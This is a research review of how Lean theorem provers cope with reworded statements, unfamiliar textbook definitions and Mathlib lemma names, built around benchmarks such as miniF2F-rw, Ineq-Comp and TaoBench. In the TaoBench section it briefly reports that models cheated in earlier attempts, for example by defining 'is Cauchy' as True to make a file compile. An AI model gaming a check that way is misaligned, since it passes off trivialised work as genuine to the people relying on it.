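The drop is also smaller with more attempts, because extra attempts hide part of the loss in any pass@k score. On the test half, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's score fell from 58.9% to 56.0% with one attempt and from 77.5% to 76.7% with 32. (The paper's text labels the second pair as pass@8, but its table gives it as pass@32.)

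### Why the validation half suffered more

Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost 7.3 points on the validation half but only 2.0 on the test half. Olejniczak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model depends on the problem forms used during model selection, when developers compare several versions of a model on the validation problems and keep the best.

Chance could explain some of the difference. The paper's error margins cover the random choice of variants, but not the uncertainty from having only 244 problems in each half. If the change in success on a single problem typically varied by 25 points, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The observed difference of 5.3 points is a little over twice that, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

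Comparing the model's scores with and without a chain of thought gives better evidence. On the original test problems, a chain of thought raises the score at eight attempts from 61.7% to 71.0%. On the original validation problems, it makes almost no difference (78.4% without and 78.1% with). When the validation problems are restated, it again helps, raising the score by 4.8 points. Something about the original wording of those problems lets the model score as well without a chain of thought.

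The effect of extra attempts suggests the same thing. Without a chain of thought, going from 8 attempts to 64 adds 5.1 points on the original test problems and 4.2 on the restated validation problems, but only 1.1 on the original validation problems. Of the original validation problems the model solves in 64 attempts, it solves nearly all within the first 8, as one would expect if it had learned their proofs.

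So the model probably was familiar with the validation half, but model selection is an unlikely cause, because picking the best of twenty versions favours one that happens to do well on those problems without teaching it their wording. Training on the problems can teach a model their wording, and developers do train on them. *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the validation half among the sources of its training problems, and *Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) specifies that its tests used a version of the prover STP trained without it. Jason Rute worried on the Lean forum in June 2024 that miniF2F had partly leaked and that developers were adapting their training data to it.

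With a chain of thought, the same model lost about as much on the validation half as on the test half. Its single-attempt score fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on the validation half and from 58.0% to 53.4% on the test half. If it has memorised proofs of the validation problems, it seems to rely on them mainly when it answers without a chain of thought. Memorised validation problems can't fully explain the sensitivity to wording, because the score also fell by 4.6 points on the test half.

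### How much of the drop comes from renaming

We can't tell from the published scores whether provers depend on familiar names, because the scores average over all the variants. The renamed variants make up about a fifth of the pool, or a sixth if the pool also includes the original statements. Each renamed variant also changes the original's algebra and keeps its mathematical vocabulary.

Renaming is unlikely to explain most of the larger drops. If the renamed variants alone had caused DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's 7.3-point loss, the model would have had to score about 36 points lower on them than on the originals, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a change like `x` to `u`.

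Restating the algebra can also lower a score by making the required proof longer. Consistent renaming cannot do this, because the old proof always works once its names are changed. Olejniczak and colleagues give an example in which the proof `h.symm`, which swaps the two sides of an equation, works for a statement containing n + 1, but Lean rejects it when the statement has 1 + n instead, even though the two expressions are equal. A model that understood both statements perfectly would still need a longer proof for the second, and each extra step is a chance to make a mistake.

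The dataset should nevertheless make it possible to separate the effect of names. The renaming prompt required GPT-5.4 to return the text before and after renaming, and a list of which name became which. Even without those records, the renamed variants should be easy to find. The first prompt kept every name fixed, so any variant with different variable names must have gone through the renaming step. Changing its names back recovers the statement it came from, and a prover's success on these two versions, which differ only in their names, could be compared directly.

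Running the renamed variants and their partners through a prover without a chain of thought would take about two days on one graphics processor, since running all the variants took four to five. Renaming the variables in the 488 originals would be simpler, because it needs no language model and no certificate.

### Splitting attempts among several wordings

Olejniczak and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. Instead of making all N attempts at one statement, their rewriting ensemble makes N/K attempts at each of K equivalent statements. If any attempt succeeds, the known rewriting turns the result into a proof of the original. When the K statements have success probabilities s₁ to s_K, the chance of at least one success is

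1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) × … × (1 − s_K)^(N/K)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt with one wording and no chance with another. A user who picks a wording at random and makes eight attempts has a 99.6% chance of success with the easier wording and none with the other, for an average of 49.8%. Splitting the eight attempts evenly between the wordings raises this to 93.8%. The split loses little if the user would have picked the easier wording, because four attempts at it are usually enough, and it gains much more if the user would have picked the other.

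Olejniczak and colleagues prove that dividing the attempts among more wordings never lowers the success rate on average, provided that nobody can tell in advance which wordings will be easier for the prover. But their results show that the original wording is usually easier. It is therefore fairer to compare the variants with using every attempt on the original, and the gains are smaller in that comparison. With 64 attempts on the test half, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B without a chain of thought solved 66.8% of problems from the original wording and 68.8% from eight variants in miniF2F-rw. Goedel-Prover-SFT did slightly worse with the variants, falling from 57.8% to 57.4%.

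They also show that the ensemble becomes fully invariant as the numbers of wordings and attempts grow without limit. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with unlimited attempts the ensemble solves every problem for which some reachable wording has any chance of success, and repeated attempts at the original wording would also solve any problem for which that wording has a chance. The ensemble is useful when the numbers of wordings and attempts are realistic.

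New problems don't come with ready-made variants, so a second version of the method generates them. It applies equations and equivalences from Mathlib to each part of the statement, combines the results into up to 20 candidates, and uses GPT-5.4 to turn them into properly written theorems. The prover gets the original and seven of these candidates. This version scored 67.6%, compared with 68.8% for the ready-made variants. In several cases, the model failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 of 16 attempts at a generated variant.

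A score called theorem surprise selects the seven candidates. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the score is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the l tokens of the statement:

ThSur(T) = −(1/l) Σ log p(Tᵢ | prompt, T₁ … Tᵢ₋₁)

A statement would score 0.69 if each of its tokens had probability 0.5, and 2.30 if each had probability 0.1. The method keeps the statements with the lowest scores, on the theory that provers do best on statements resembling their training data. Names are tokens too, so they affect the score, and a statement that uses the name `x` will usually score lower than the same statement with `qel` instead.

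The paper doesn't test this theory directly. Every version of the method in its comparison uses theorem surprise, so it's unclear whether choosing familiar-looking statements works better than choosing at random.

### Provers that read the proof state

With a next-tactic prover, by contrast, Lean first compiles the statement into a proof state, which lists the current assumptions and the goal. The model reads that state and proposes one tactic, Lean applies it, and the model reads the new state.

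Compilation removes some differences of wording. Two statements that differ only in layout, or in using `Real.pi` instead of π, can produce the same state, and the model then has the same chance of success on both. Compilation also removes the theorem's name, so the model can't use a label like `putnam_1988_b1` to identify the problem. If the prover samples one tactic after another, it also continues from a given state in the same way regardless of how it got there. Olejniczak and colleagues call this proof equivariance, and point out that it can fail when the prover searches many branches on a limited budget.

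But variable names remain in the model's input, because the model receives the proof state as Lean displays it to people. Renaming `hd` to `h7` in the Natural Number Game proof therefore puts `h7` in the input. The input also includes the names of all the definitions involved, so obfuscating `+` as `tarp` changes it just as it does for a whole-proof prover.

Reading the proof state does not help with changes to the algebra either, because those changes produce a different state. The next-tactic prover InternLM2.5-StepProver did worse than most whole-proof provers on the altered inequalities of Ineq-Comp.

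### Inequalities that need one more step

Zhao and colleagues built Ineq-Comp from 75 introductory olympiad inequalities, each with a human-written Lean proof. A third rely on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), a third on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the rest on other standard methods.

Altering each inequality in two ways produced 150 new problems. Duplication writes the inequality a second time with fresh variables and multiplies the two copies, or adds them if multiplying would be invalid. For non-negative numbers, a² + b² ≥ 2ab would become (a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ 4abcd. Substitution replaces each variable with an expression such as its square root, which would give a + b ≥ 2√(ab). A person who has proved the original can usually prove either version quickly. But the new versions aren't equivalent to the original, so a lower score on them does not violate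 success invariance.

The table shows the percentage of the 25 AM-GM problems solved at pass@32.

| Prover | Original | Duplicated | Substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0 | 58.6 | 52.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4 | 11.7 | 45.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6 | 0.4 | 14.0 |

Even with 3,200 attempts, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved only 4% of the duplicated problems. InternLM2.5-StepProver solved none, though it solved 44% of the originals with its largest budget.

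These drops are much larger than those on miniF2F-rw, but Lean's tactics may be part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues found that most models barely use the classical inequalities in their proofs, even when their comments name the right one. They mostly call `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for a proof by multiplying known inequalities together, and supply it with the fact that squares are non-negative. In the example above, duplication doubles both the number of variables and the degree, which makes that search far harder. A model that relies on `nlinarith` may therefore fail even if it recognises the problem.

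Zhao and colleagues put the proof of the original inequality in the prompt to see whether models could reuse a known argument. They conclude that models continued to struggle, but their results are more mixed. With 128 attempts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model, solved 84.0% of the duplicated Cauchy–Schwarz problems when given the proof, up from 32.6% without it. It improved by at least 17 points in five of the six groups of altered problems. The exception was the duplicated AM-GM group, where it solved 16.0% with the proof and 19.2% without it. Much of this model's difficulty seems to have been in finding the original argument.

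They also fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-SFT on about 8,000 proofs of problems generated from the 25 AM-GM inequalities. Its score on the duplicated AM-GM problems rose to 56% at 3,200 attempts, but it barely improved on substituted problems or on those built from the other 50 inequalities. The model had learned to handle duplication for the inequalities it was trained on, but not the general method of proving each half and multiplying the results.

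### Training on altered statements

Tian and colleagues tried to make a prover more robust by giving it more varied training problems. One of their methods, EvolAST, parses a theorem's statement into a tree and restates it by applying seven rules at random, including reordering hypotheses, swapping the two sides of a sum, and turning a < b into b > a. None of the rules renames anything. Their other two methods use language models to write new theorems. One carries the logical structure of an existing theorem into another field of mathematics, and the other makes an existing theorem easier or harder.

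The resulting model, EvolProver, has 7 billion parameters and answers without a chain of thought. It solved 34.0% of the altered problems in Ineq-Comp at pass@32, compared with 14.9% for a version trained only on the public data. The gain on the original inequalities was smaller, from 43.3% to 52.2%.

Almost none of this improvement came from restating theorems. A version trained with the new theorems but without EvolAST solved 33.1% of the altered problems, so EvolAST added about one percentage point, or one or two problems out of 150. The new theorems may have helped because they were more varied, or EvolProver may have learned better proof techniques from their proofs, which came from two strong provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

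The rewriting ensemble helped DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B more on the same altered problems. With 64 attempts, it raised the model's score from 37.3% to 45.5%, while the model's score on the original inequalities fell from 66.7% to 64.7%.

### Thirty problems restated by experts

Mechanical rewriting rarely makes a problem look like a different one. In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians with graduate training restated 30 university-level problems by hand so that they looked substantially different but required the same reasoning. One of the original problems is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) fill a certain triangle. The restated version is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points.

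Yuan and colleagues counted the problems for which a system proved one version and not the other.

| System | Only the original proved | Only the restated version proved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |

Of the fourteen systems they tested, eleven did better on the originals and three did equally well on both versions. The direction is consistent, but the counts are tiny. If the two versions were equally hard for Goedel-Prover-V2, all six differences would favor the same version about 3% of the time, and one such result among fourteen systems is not very surprising. The fourteen results also aren't independent. Six of the systems, all based on earlier DeepSeek or Goedel provers, have the same counts of 4 and 2, so the same few problems may be responsible each time.

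Some of the restated problems may also be harder to prove in Lean. In the triangle example, the original statement spells out the weighted averages. A prover given the restated version must first connect "smallest convex set" with weighted averages, either by proving the connection or by finding it in Mathlib. Finding the right lemma is often difficult, and Yuan and colleagues note that models sometimes cite lemmas that do not exist. A system could therefore fail because of poor knowledge of Mathlib, even if the unfamiliar wording caused no trouble.

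## The same analysis exercises under unfamiliar definitions

In Yuan and colleagues' triangle problem, a prover first had to connect two descriptions of the same set. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests provers on differences like that one, using 150 exercises from a first course in analysis, each stated once with a textbook's own definitions and once with Mathlib's. On average, five prover configurations solved 38% of the textbook versions and 63% of the Mathlib versions. The gap is much larger than any on miniF2F-rw, but a new definition changes far more than a new name does. It also takes away the lemmas and tactics that went with the old definition, which probably explains most of the gap.

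The exercises come from Terence Tao's *Analysis I*, for which he announced a Lean companion in May 2025. Tao (2025) reported on the Lean forum, in *Formalization complete*, that its main content was finished by July. The companion leaves the book's exercises as `sorry` for readers to fill in. According to Tao's project description on the package index Reservoir, *Lean formalization of Analysis I*, much of the material duplicates Mathlib with slightly different definitions, but the companion gradually switches to Mathlib's. Chapter 2, for example, builds its own natural numbers, but every later chapter uses Mathlib's.

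### Renaming a concept and redefining it

A proof still works after a consistent renaming, but it may fail after a redefinition, even if both definitions describe the same object. In Lean's own arithmetic, as in the Natural Number Game, 0 + n = n needs induction but n + 0 = n does not. Tao defines addition by recursion on the first number instead of the second, so there n + 0 = n needs induction and 0 + n = n does not. A step that `rfl` proves in one system can therefore fail in the other.

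Tao's natural numbers are also a different type from Lean's own, so Mathlib's theorems about ℕ don't apply to them until someone proves that the two types match. The companion includes this proof at the end of Chapter 2.

Most of the names, however, stay informative. Tao calls the type of natural numbers `Nat` and the successor function `succ`, and a later chapter calls convergence `Convergesto`. TaoBench keeps many of these cues but leaves out most of the earlier theorems, whereas Li's scrambled game removed such cues, kept the definitions, and listed every earlier theorem in the prompt.

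### Building the pairs

Each textbook version has to compile without the rest of the companion. Taylor and colleagues used a program called JiXia to trace every definition an exercise refers to, directly or through other definitions. A language model then copied those definitions into one file, looked up any notation JiXia had missed, and compiled the file until Lean accepted it.

The final instructions required the model to copy definitions word for word because models had cheated in earlier attempts. For example, a model might get a file to compile by defining "is Cauchy" as `True`. A Cauchy sequence is one whose terms eventually get as close together as anyone likes, but with the definition `True`, every sequence would be Cauchy and the exercise would be trivial.

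They also told it to include only what the statement needs in order to compile. Lemmas that would help with the proof usually aren't needed for that, so most of them are missing from the prompt. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a successful proof often needs material from outside the prompt, and leave finding all the useful context to future work.

For the Mathlib versions, GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise using only Mathlib's definitions and revised it until it compiled. JiXia then extracted the proof state of each version, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the two were equivalent. It rejected 154 drafts, about twice as many as failed to compile.

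Three human annotators who had taken a comparable course and knew Lean then checked the pairs. Taylor and colleagues report 33 corrected translations, but in their appendix they attribute only 11 to the human review. The others probably came from a later round, in which GPT-5 Pro graded the translations and one annotator went through its suggestions. The human annotators rated 108 pairs as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, with small differences that come from the definitions. All three annotators checked 30 of the pairs, and only one checked each of the other 120.

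This is weaker evidence of equivalence than the Lean-checked certificates for miniF2F-rw. Some Mathlib versions may still be easier than they should be. But the average prover solved 39 more problems in the Mathlib versions, and the annotators are unlikely to have missed that many translation errors.

### The scores

The specialised provers had 128 attempts at each problem and the general models had eight. The table gives the percentage of the 150 problems that each model solved at least once.

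| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no chain of thought | 128 | 38.0 | 54.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, chain of thought | 128 | 41.3 | 69.3 | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3 | 70.7 | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0 | 64.7 | 12.7 |
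| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0 | 60.7 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 22.7 |

Taylor and colleagues report an average drop of roughly 26%. That figure is in percentage points, since the average for the five prover configurations falls from 63.5% to 37.6%. In relative terms, the provers solve about 41% fewer problems.

A chain of thought widened the gap, raising DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's score by almost 15 points on the Mathlib versions but only about three on Tao's. On miniF2F-rw, provers that reasoned first generally lost less when the wording changed, but reasoning first doesn't seem to help much with new definitions. Increasing Goedel-Prover-V2's size from 8 to 32 billion parameters did help, adding 12 points to its score on Tao's versions and two on Mathlib's.

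GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gaps. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a better ability to use information in the prompt, not to greater skill at proving theorems, since both models scored below the best provers on the Mathlib versions. But the provers had sixteen times as many attempts. With 128 attempts each, the general models might have scored higher than the provers on both versions. DeepSeek-V3.2, also a general model, has a gap about as large as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's.

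### Three chapters account for nearly all of it

Taylor and colleagues sorted the exercises by how many local definitions each one needs. For the 35 exercises that need none, average scores are similar, at 67.1% for Tao's version and 68.1% for Mathlib's. For the 34 that need ten or more, the averages are 6.4% for Tao's version and 53.4% for Mathlib's.

These averages seem to cover the five prover configurations and GPT-5.1, in which case the 6.4% is 13 successes out of 204. The gap is already more than 40 points for exercises with five to nine definitions, and the overall totals imply that it is less than seven points for those with one to four. So a few unfamiliar definitions lowered success rates only slightly, and most of the drop began at around five.

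Models may lose track when they have to handle many new definitions at once, but the exercises with many definitions may also come from particular parts of the book. The scores by chapter, combined here for the five prover configurations, show that the gap is spread unevenly.

| Chapter | Exercises | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | 2 | 0% | 100% |
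| Set theory | 64 | 26% | 76% |
| Integers and rationals | 6 | 90% | 90% |
| Real numbers | 25 | 66% | 61% |
| Limits of sequences | 12 | 27% | 42% |
| Series | 6 | 0% | 50% |
| Infinite sets | 6 | 43% | 53% |
| Continuous functions | 16 | 51% | 46% |
| Differentiation | 4 | 35% | 45% |
| Riemann integral | 9 | 29% | 38% |

Set theory accounts for 83% of the successes that the provers lost, and set theory, natural numbers and series together account for 96%. In the other seven chapters, which contain 78 of the 150 exercises, the provers solved 51% of Tao's versions and 53% of Mathlib's. The 26-point average gap would have been far smaller if the benchmark had drawn fewer exercises from the chapter on sets.

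The general models may differ most from the provers in that chapter too. GPT-5.1 solved 41 of the 64 set theory exercises under Tao's definitions, while the best prover solved 25. On the Mathlib versions, they solved almost the same number (51 and 52).

### Backwards induction without a library

In one of the two exercises about natural numbers, a property P holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, and the goal is to prove that if P holds for some number n, it holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

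Tao defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a. The natural proof shows by induction on a that P(m + a) implies P(m). In the zero case, the prover has P(m + 0) and must derive P(m), which requires the equation m + 0 = m. In the successor case, it has P(m + (a + 1)) and must rewrite this as P((m + a) + 1). The assumption about P then gives P(m + a), and the induction hypothesis gives P(m).

With Tao's addition, each of those equations needs its own induction, though both look too obvious to need a proof. Neither is harder than the game's `zero_add`. A prover used to Lean's numbers may well try `rfl`, which proves both equations for those numbers but fails with Tao's definition.

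Tao's book proves both equations earlier in the same section, so a student could cite them. The prompt leaves them out because the exercise compiles without them. The prover has to identify the missing equations, state them and prove them before it can finish.

In the Mathlib version, the library already contains these facts and many others about ≤. Lean's `omega` tactic also settles simple arithmetic about Lean's own natural numbers and integers, but it doesn't work on Tao's type. The proof for the Mathlib version is therefore shorter as well as more familiar. Taylor and colleagues call the result brittleness to moved definitions rather than a difference in mathematical difficulty. The mathematics is equally difficult in both versions, but the formal task is harder with Tao's definitions.

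### The squeeze theorem

The result was slightly in the opposite direction for the other example that Taylor and colleagues discuss, the squeeze theorem. Under this theorem, if f ≤ g ≤ h on a set E, and f and h both converge to L at a point x₀, then so does g.

Tao defines convergence in the way most students learn it. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε for every x in E within δ of x₀. To prove the theorem, take the δ that works for f and the δ that works for h, and use the smaller one. For every x in E that close to x₀,

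L − ε < f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) < L + ε

and so |g(x) − L| < ε.

Mathlib defines convergence with filters, a general way to express conditions such as "near a point" and "for large n". The proof turns the inequalities on E into statements about points of E near x₀, then applies a squeeze lemma for filters. It can be very short, but the model has to use the right lemmas.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version in 2 of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the explicit definition suits this model better, which is plausible but rests on only two proofs. If the versions were equally hard, both proofs would be of Tao's version about a quarter of the time. The result is at least some evidence that Tao's version wasn't much harder.

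The exercise also leaves far more of Mathlib usable than backwards induction does. Tao's definition of convergence is new, but the real numbers, the absolute value and the inequalities come from Mathlib, so once the prover unfolds the definition, it can use the usual lemmas and tactics for real numbers.

### Prompts without the definitions

Taylor and colleagues also ran the provers on Tao's versions with the definitions removed from the prompt. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 solved problems to 46, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with a chain of thought fell from 62 to 44. Kimina-Prover-8B fell only from 33 to 30.

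The model solved some exercises without seeing the local definitions. Many of these exercises didn't need them, and others used definitions close enough to Mathlib's that a guess from the name was sufficient. Taylor and colleagues also found that the proofs often used Mathlib's constructions to avoid the main difficulty of the exercise. They don't say whether Lean had Tao's definitions when it checked these proofs. If it didn't, a statement about `Nat` would have referred to Lean's built-in natural numbers, and the model would have proved a different and easier theorem.

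Every prover did worse without definitions in the prompt, which is evidence against Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that provers don't reliably benefit from the definitions and that including them can even be "actively harmful". If the definitions did harm, a prover would have solved some exercises only after they were removed, but Taylor and colleagues don't report any such exercises.

### Which change matters most

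Changing the definitions also changes the length of the prompt, the lemmas that a proof can cite and the tactics that work. In the printed examples, the Mathlib version also imports the whole library and switches off Lean's time limit for checking a proof, while Tao's version imports only a few modules and keeps the limit. These settings probably matter little by themselves, because the scores are level when an exercise needs no local definitions.

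Long prompts could hurt specialised provers, which are trained largely on short, self-contained problems. Adding ten irrelevant definitions to the Mathlib versions could test this, but Taylor and colleagues didn't run that comparison. The provers could also reason for at most 8,192 tokens, which leaves less room for planning when the proof has to include its own supporting lemmas.

Missing lemmas are a stronger candidate, because an experiment on software verification has tested their effect more directly. *VeriBase* (2026) removed the human-written supporting theorems from a benchmark of Lean proofs about programs. Three models then solved 56.3% of the tasks on average, and 77.0% when they were given a library of machine-written theorems instead. One of the models, GLM 5.2, solved 81.0% with that library and 84.0% with the original theorems. The models couldn't have memorised the new lemmas,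 yet having them raised the average by about 20 points. The tasks differ from Tao's exercises, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it is large enough to explain most of a 26-point gap.

The scores by chapter mostly support this explanation. The chapters on natural numbers and sets rebuild basic objects for which Mathlib has hundreds of lemmas and good automation. Later chapters redefine more advanced ideas, such as continuity, but increasingly rely on Mathlib for the underlying objects, and there the gap nearly disappears. Two chapters fit the explanation less well. The provers solved none of the exercises on series, though there are only six. They also did slightly better with Tao's definitions in the chapter where he builds the real numbers from scratch, but the published scores don't show how many of its 25 exercises use the new construction.

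Unfamiliar names are unlikely to be a major cause, since `Nat` and `Convergesto` mean roughly what a reader would guess. Familiar names might even do some harm, because a model that sees `Nat` may try `omega` or a Mathlib lemma about ℕ, and Lean will reject the proof. Renaming Tao's type to `Vok` could then raise the score, because the model would be less likely to mistake it for Lean's `Nat`.

To measure the effect of the definition alone, an experimenter could copy Lean's own definition of the natural numbers into a new type with a new name. The definition would be familiar, but `omega` and Lean's lemmas about the natural numbers would not work on the new type. If provers did as badly on this copy as on Tao's numbers, the unfamiliar definition could not be the cause.

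TaoAnalysisBench (2026), a later dataset on Hugging Face, has 593 exercises in three forms. Two of them resemble Taylor and colleagues' pair. The third keeps Tao's definitions but imports the companion's files and makes about 1,500 of the book's lemmas available to automatic tactics such as `simp`. If a prover scored higher on this form than on the textbook form, the difference would show how much the missing lemmas and automation had lowered its score. Any remaining gap between this form and the Mathlib form would have to come from something else, such as the definitions themselves or the prover's greater experience with Mathlib. The dataset's page gives no scores.

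### Other fields and newer models

Specialised provers do even worse in a field that Mathlib doesn't cover. In *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) tested models on 90 theorems about words (sequences of symbols). Existing specialised provers solved between 1.1% and 8.9% of them, and a general model without special tools solved 58.9%. LAMP, an agent system that puts the source of a purpose-built library into the prompt and retries after errors, solved 96.7%. That improvement combines the effects of the library, the tools and the retries. The theorems have no Mathlib versions to compare with, so the low scores can't show how much harm the unfamiliar definitions did. The same limitation applies to *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which takes 1,000 problems from applied mathematics textbooks. Many of those problems depend on local definitions.

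The provers in Taylor and colleagues' experiment are weak by current standards. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solves 86 of PutnamBench's 672 problems, while Aleph solved 668 in a run before its perfect score in August. Newer systems also search for lemmas and write whatever supporting theory they need, which the instructions in *AutoformBench* (2026) require.

No one seems to have published results for such systems on Tao's exercises in both forms. The closest evidence comes from a blogger, Rado, who worked through the companion with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rado reports in *Leaning on AI* that two agents completed sections 6.2 to 6.4 in one weekend in February 2026, with about two hours of human attention. In Taylor and colleagues' test, no model had solved more than 4 of the 12 exercises from Chapter 6 under Tao's definitions. A follow-up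 post, *Human Intuition, AI Formalization*, describes a harder exercise from Chapter 8, on rearranging a series so that it converges to any chosen value. Claude proved it without help after about a day. Rado then reworked the proof with Claude, and the final version is more than 300 lines long.

Unlike the provers, these agents could cite earlier results in the full companion, read Lean's error messages, and keep trying. The account also comes from one user and has no Mathlib versions for comparison. Even so, it makes it unlikely that Tao's definitions are themselves a serious obstacle for a strong model.

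Research projects in Lean also tend to introduce their own definitions. *Turing Agent* (2026) reports that its own system and Claude Code solved between 82% and 87% of the theorems in RLMEval, a benchmark drawn from such projects, on the first attempt. However, the task is to formalise a proof, so an agent may not have to discover the argument.

Any retest on Tao's exercises now has to allow for contamination. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out in April 2025, before Tao announced the companion, so the model can't have learned solutions from it. Tao keeps solutions out of the main repository, but readers have published their own, including *My solutions to Tao's Analysis I, formalized in Lean* on the code-hosting site Tangled. A newer model may have seen those in training, so a smaller gap could reflect memorised proofs in Tao's notation.

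## Library lemmas cited from memory

Much of the gap on Tao's exercises probably arose because Mathlib has lemmas about its own definitions, while the prompt lacked the corresponding lemmas for Tao's. To use a Mathlib lemma directly, a proof has to contain its exact name, which a prover without a search tool must remember or guess. This is the most literal form of dependence on names and the easiest to remove, because a model that can search the library doesn't have to remember what is in it.

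### How Mathlib names its lemmas

Mathlib's naming rules translate a lemma's statement into words. Common symbols have fixed words, such as `add` for +, `sub` for −, `le` for ≤ and `dvd` for "divides". Contributors put these words in roughly the order the symbols appear, and often add a short word for the kind of fact. The ending of `add_comm` stands for commutativity, so the lemma is a + b = b + a. Hypotheses come after the word `of`, so `lt_of_le_of_lt` is the lemma that a < c follows from a ≤ b and b < c. A prefix such as `Nat.` or `Int.`, called a namespace, usually gives the type of object the lemma is about.

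Suppose a proof about natural numbers needs n − m + m = n and already has the assumption m ≤ n. The left side subtracts m and then adds it, and the two cancel. That suggests the name `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, which exists and finishes the proof:

```
example (n m : ℕ) (h : m ≤ n) : n - m + m = n :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

The name leaves out the condition m ≤ n, which matters because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. A model that guessed the name without having learned the lemma might omit `h`.

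Other guesses fail. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) gives `Int.toNat_add_of_nonneg` as an example of a name that models made up. The function `Int.toNat` turns an integer into a natural number and sends negative integers to 0. For integers that aren't negative, converting a sum gives the same result as converting each number and adding. The invented name follows the naming rules for that fact, but Lean has it under the shorter name `Int.toNat_add`.

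Their other example, `Padic.valuation_nonneg`, is worse because a lemma with this name would be false unless it had an extra condition. The valuation of a p-adic number measures how many times the prime p divides it, and it can be negative (1/p has valuation −1). The true statement is about p-adic integers. Mathlib calls it `PadicInt.valuation_coe_nonneg`, and it is one of the test problems in the same study. A plausible name can therefore hide a mathematical mistake as well as a spelling mistake. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark in abstract algebra, makes a similar distinction between theorems that models make up and real ones whose names they guess wrongly.

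### How often models invent names

Klingner and colleagues tested fourteen models on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 theorems from miniCTX, a benchmark that supplies new definitions and lemmas before each theorem. Each model made 32 separate attempts at every problem. In a second run, it had up to 32 turns to correct one proof using Lean's error messages. Of about 56,000 failures, 7.7% involved a name that Lean couldn't resolve.

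The share is much higher when models translate English statements into Lean, as four OpenAI models did in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026). A typical error was writing `SimpleGroup` instead of Mathlib's `IsSimpleGroup`.

| Task | Source | Unknown names as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Proving miniF2F problems | Klingner and colleagues | 5.6% |
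| Proving miniCTX theorems | Klingner and colleagues | 9.3% |
| Translating miniF2F statements | *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures* | 10–21%, depending on the model |
| Translating undergraduate theorems (ProofNet#) | *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures* | 34–50%, depending on the model |

In both studies, unknown names are more common outside competition problems. This makes sense because miniF2F needs little beyond numbers and basic functions, while undergraduate mathematics uses much more of Mathlib's vocabulary.

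These figures are an inexact measure of invented names. Klingner and colleagues count unknown tactics along with unknown lemmas. In *MA-ProofBench*, a benchmark of 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that Lean also reports an unknown name when a model cites a real theorem without its namespace. They identify incomplete proofs and errors about Mathlib's contents as the two main types of failure, but their text gives only combined counts. Yuan and colleagues list invented names among four recurring problems in MathAdv but don't give a rate.

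The counts probably understate how many failures come from poor recall of the library. A model that can't reliably recall a lemma's name may try to prove the fact from scratch instead of citing the lemma. If that attempt fails, the counts record it as an unfinished proof or a misused tactic.

A low rate also doesn't mean a prover is good. In Klingner and colleagues' data, unknown names caused only 2.5% of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's failures, compared with 15.1% for the general model GPT-OSS-120B, yet GPT-OSS did far better on miniCTX. Goedel-Prover failed more often for other reasons, such as invalid syntax.

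### Searching the library

People who write Lean proofs don't remember most of Mathlib either. LeanSearch takes a description in ordinary language and returns lemmas with a similar meaning. Loogle takes a pattern, so the query `?a - ?b + ?b = ?a` finds lemmas containing an expression of that shape. Yuan and colleagues used both to find out which of their problems they could state with Mathlib's definitions. Lean's `exact?` tactic also searches for a lemma that proves the current goal.

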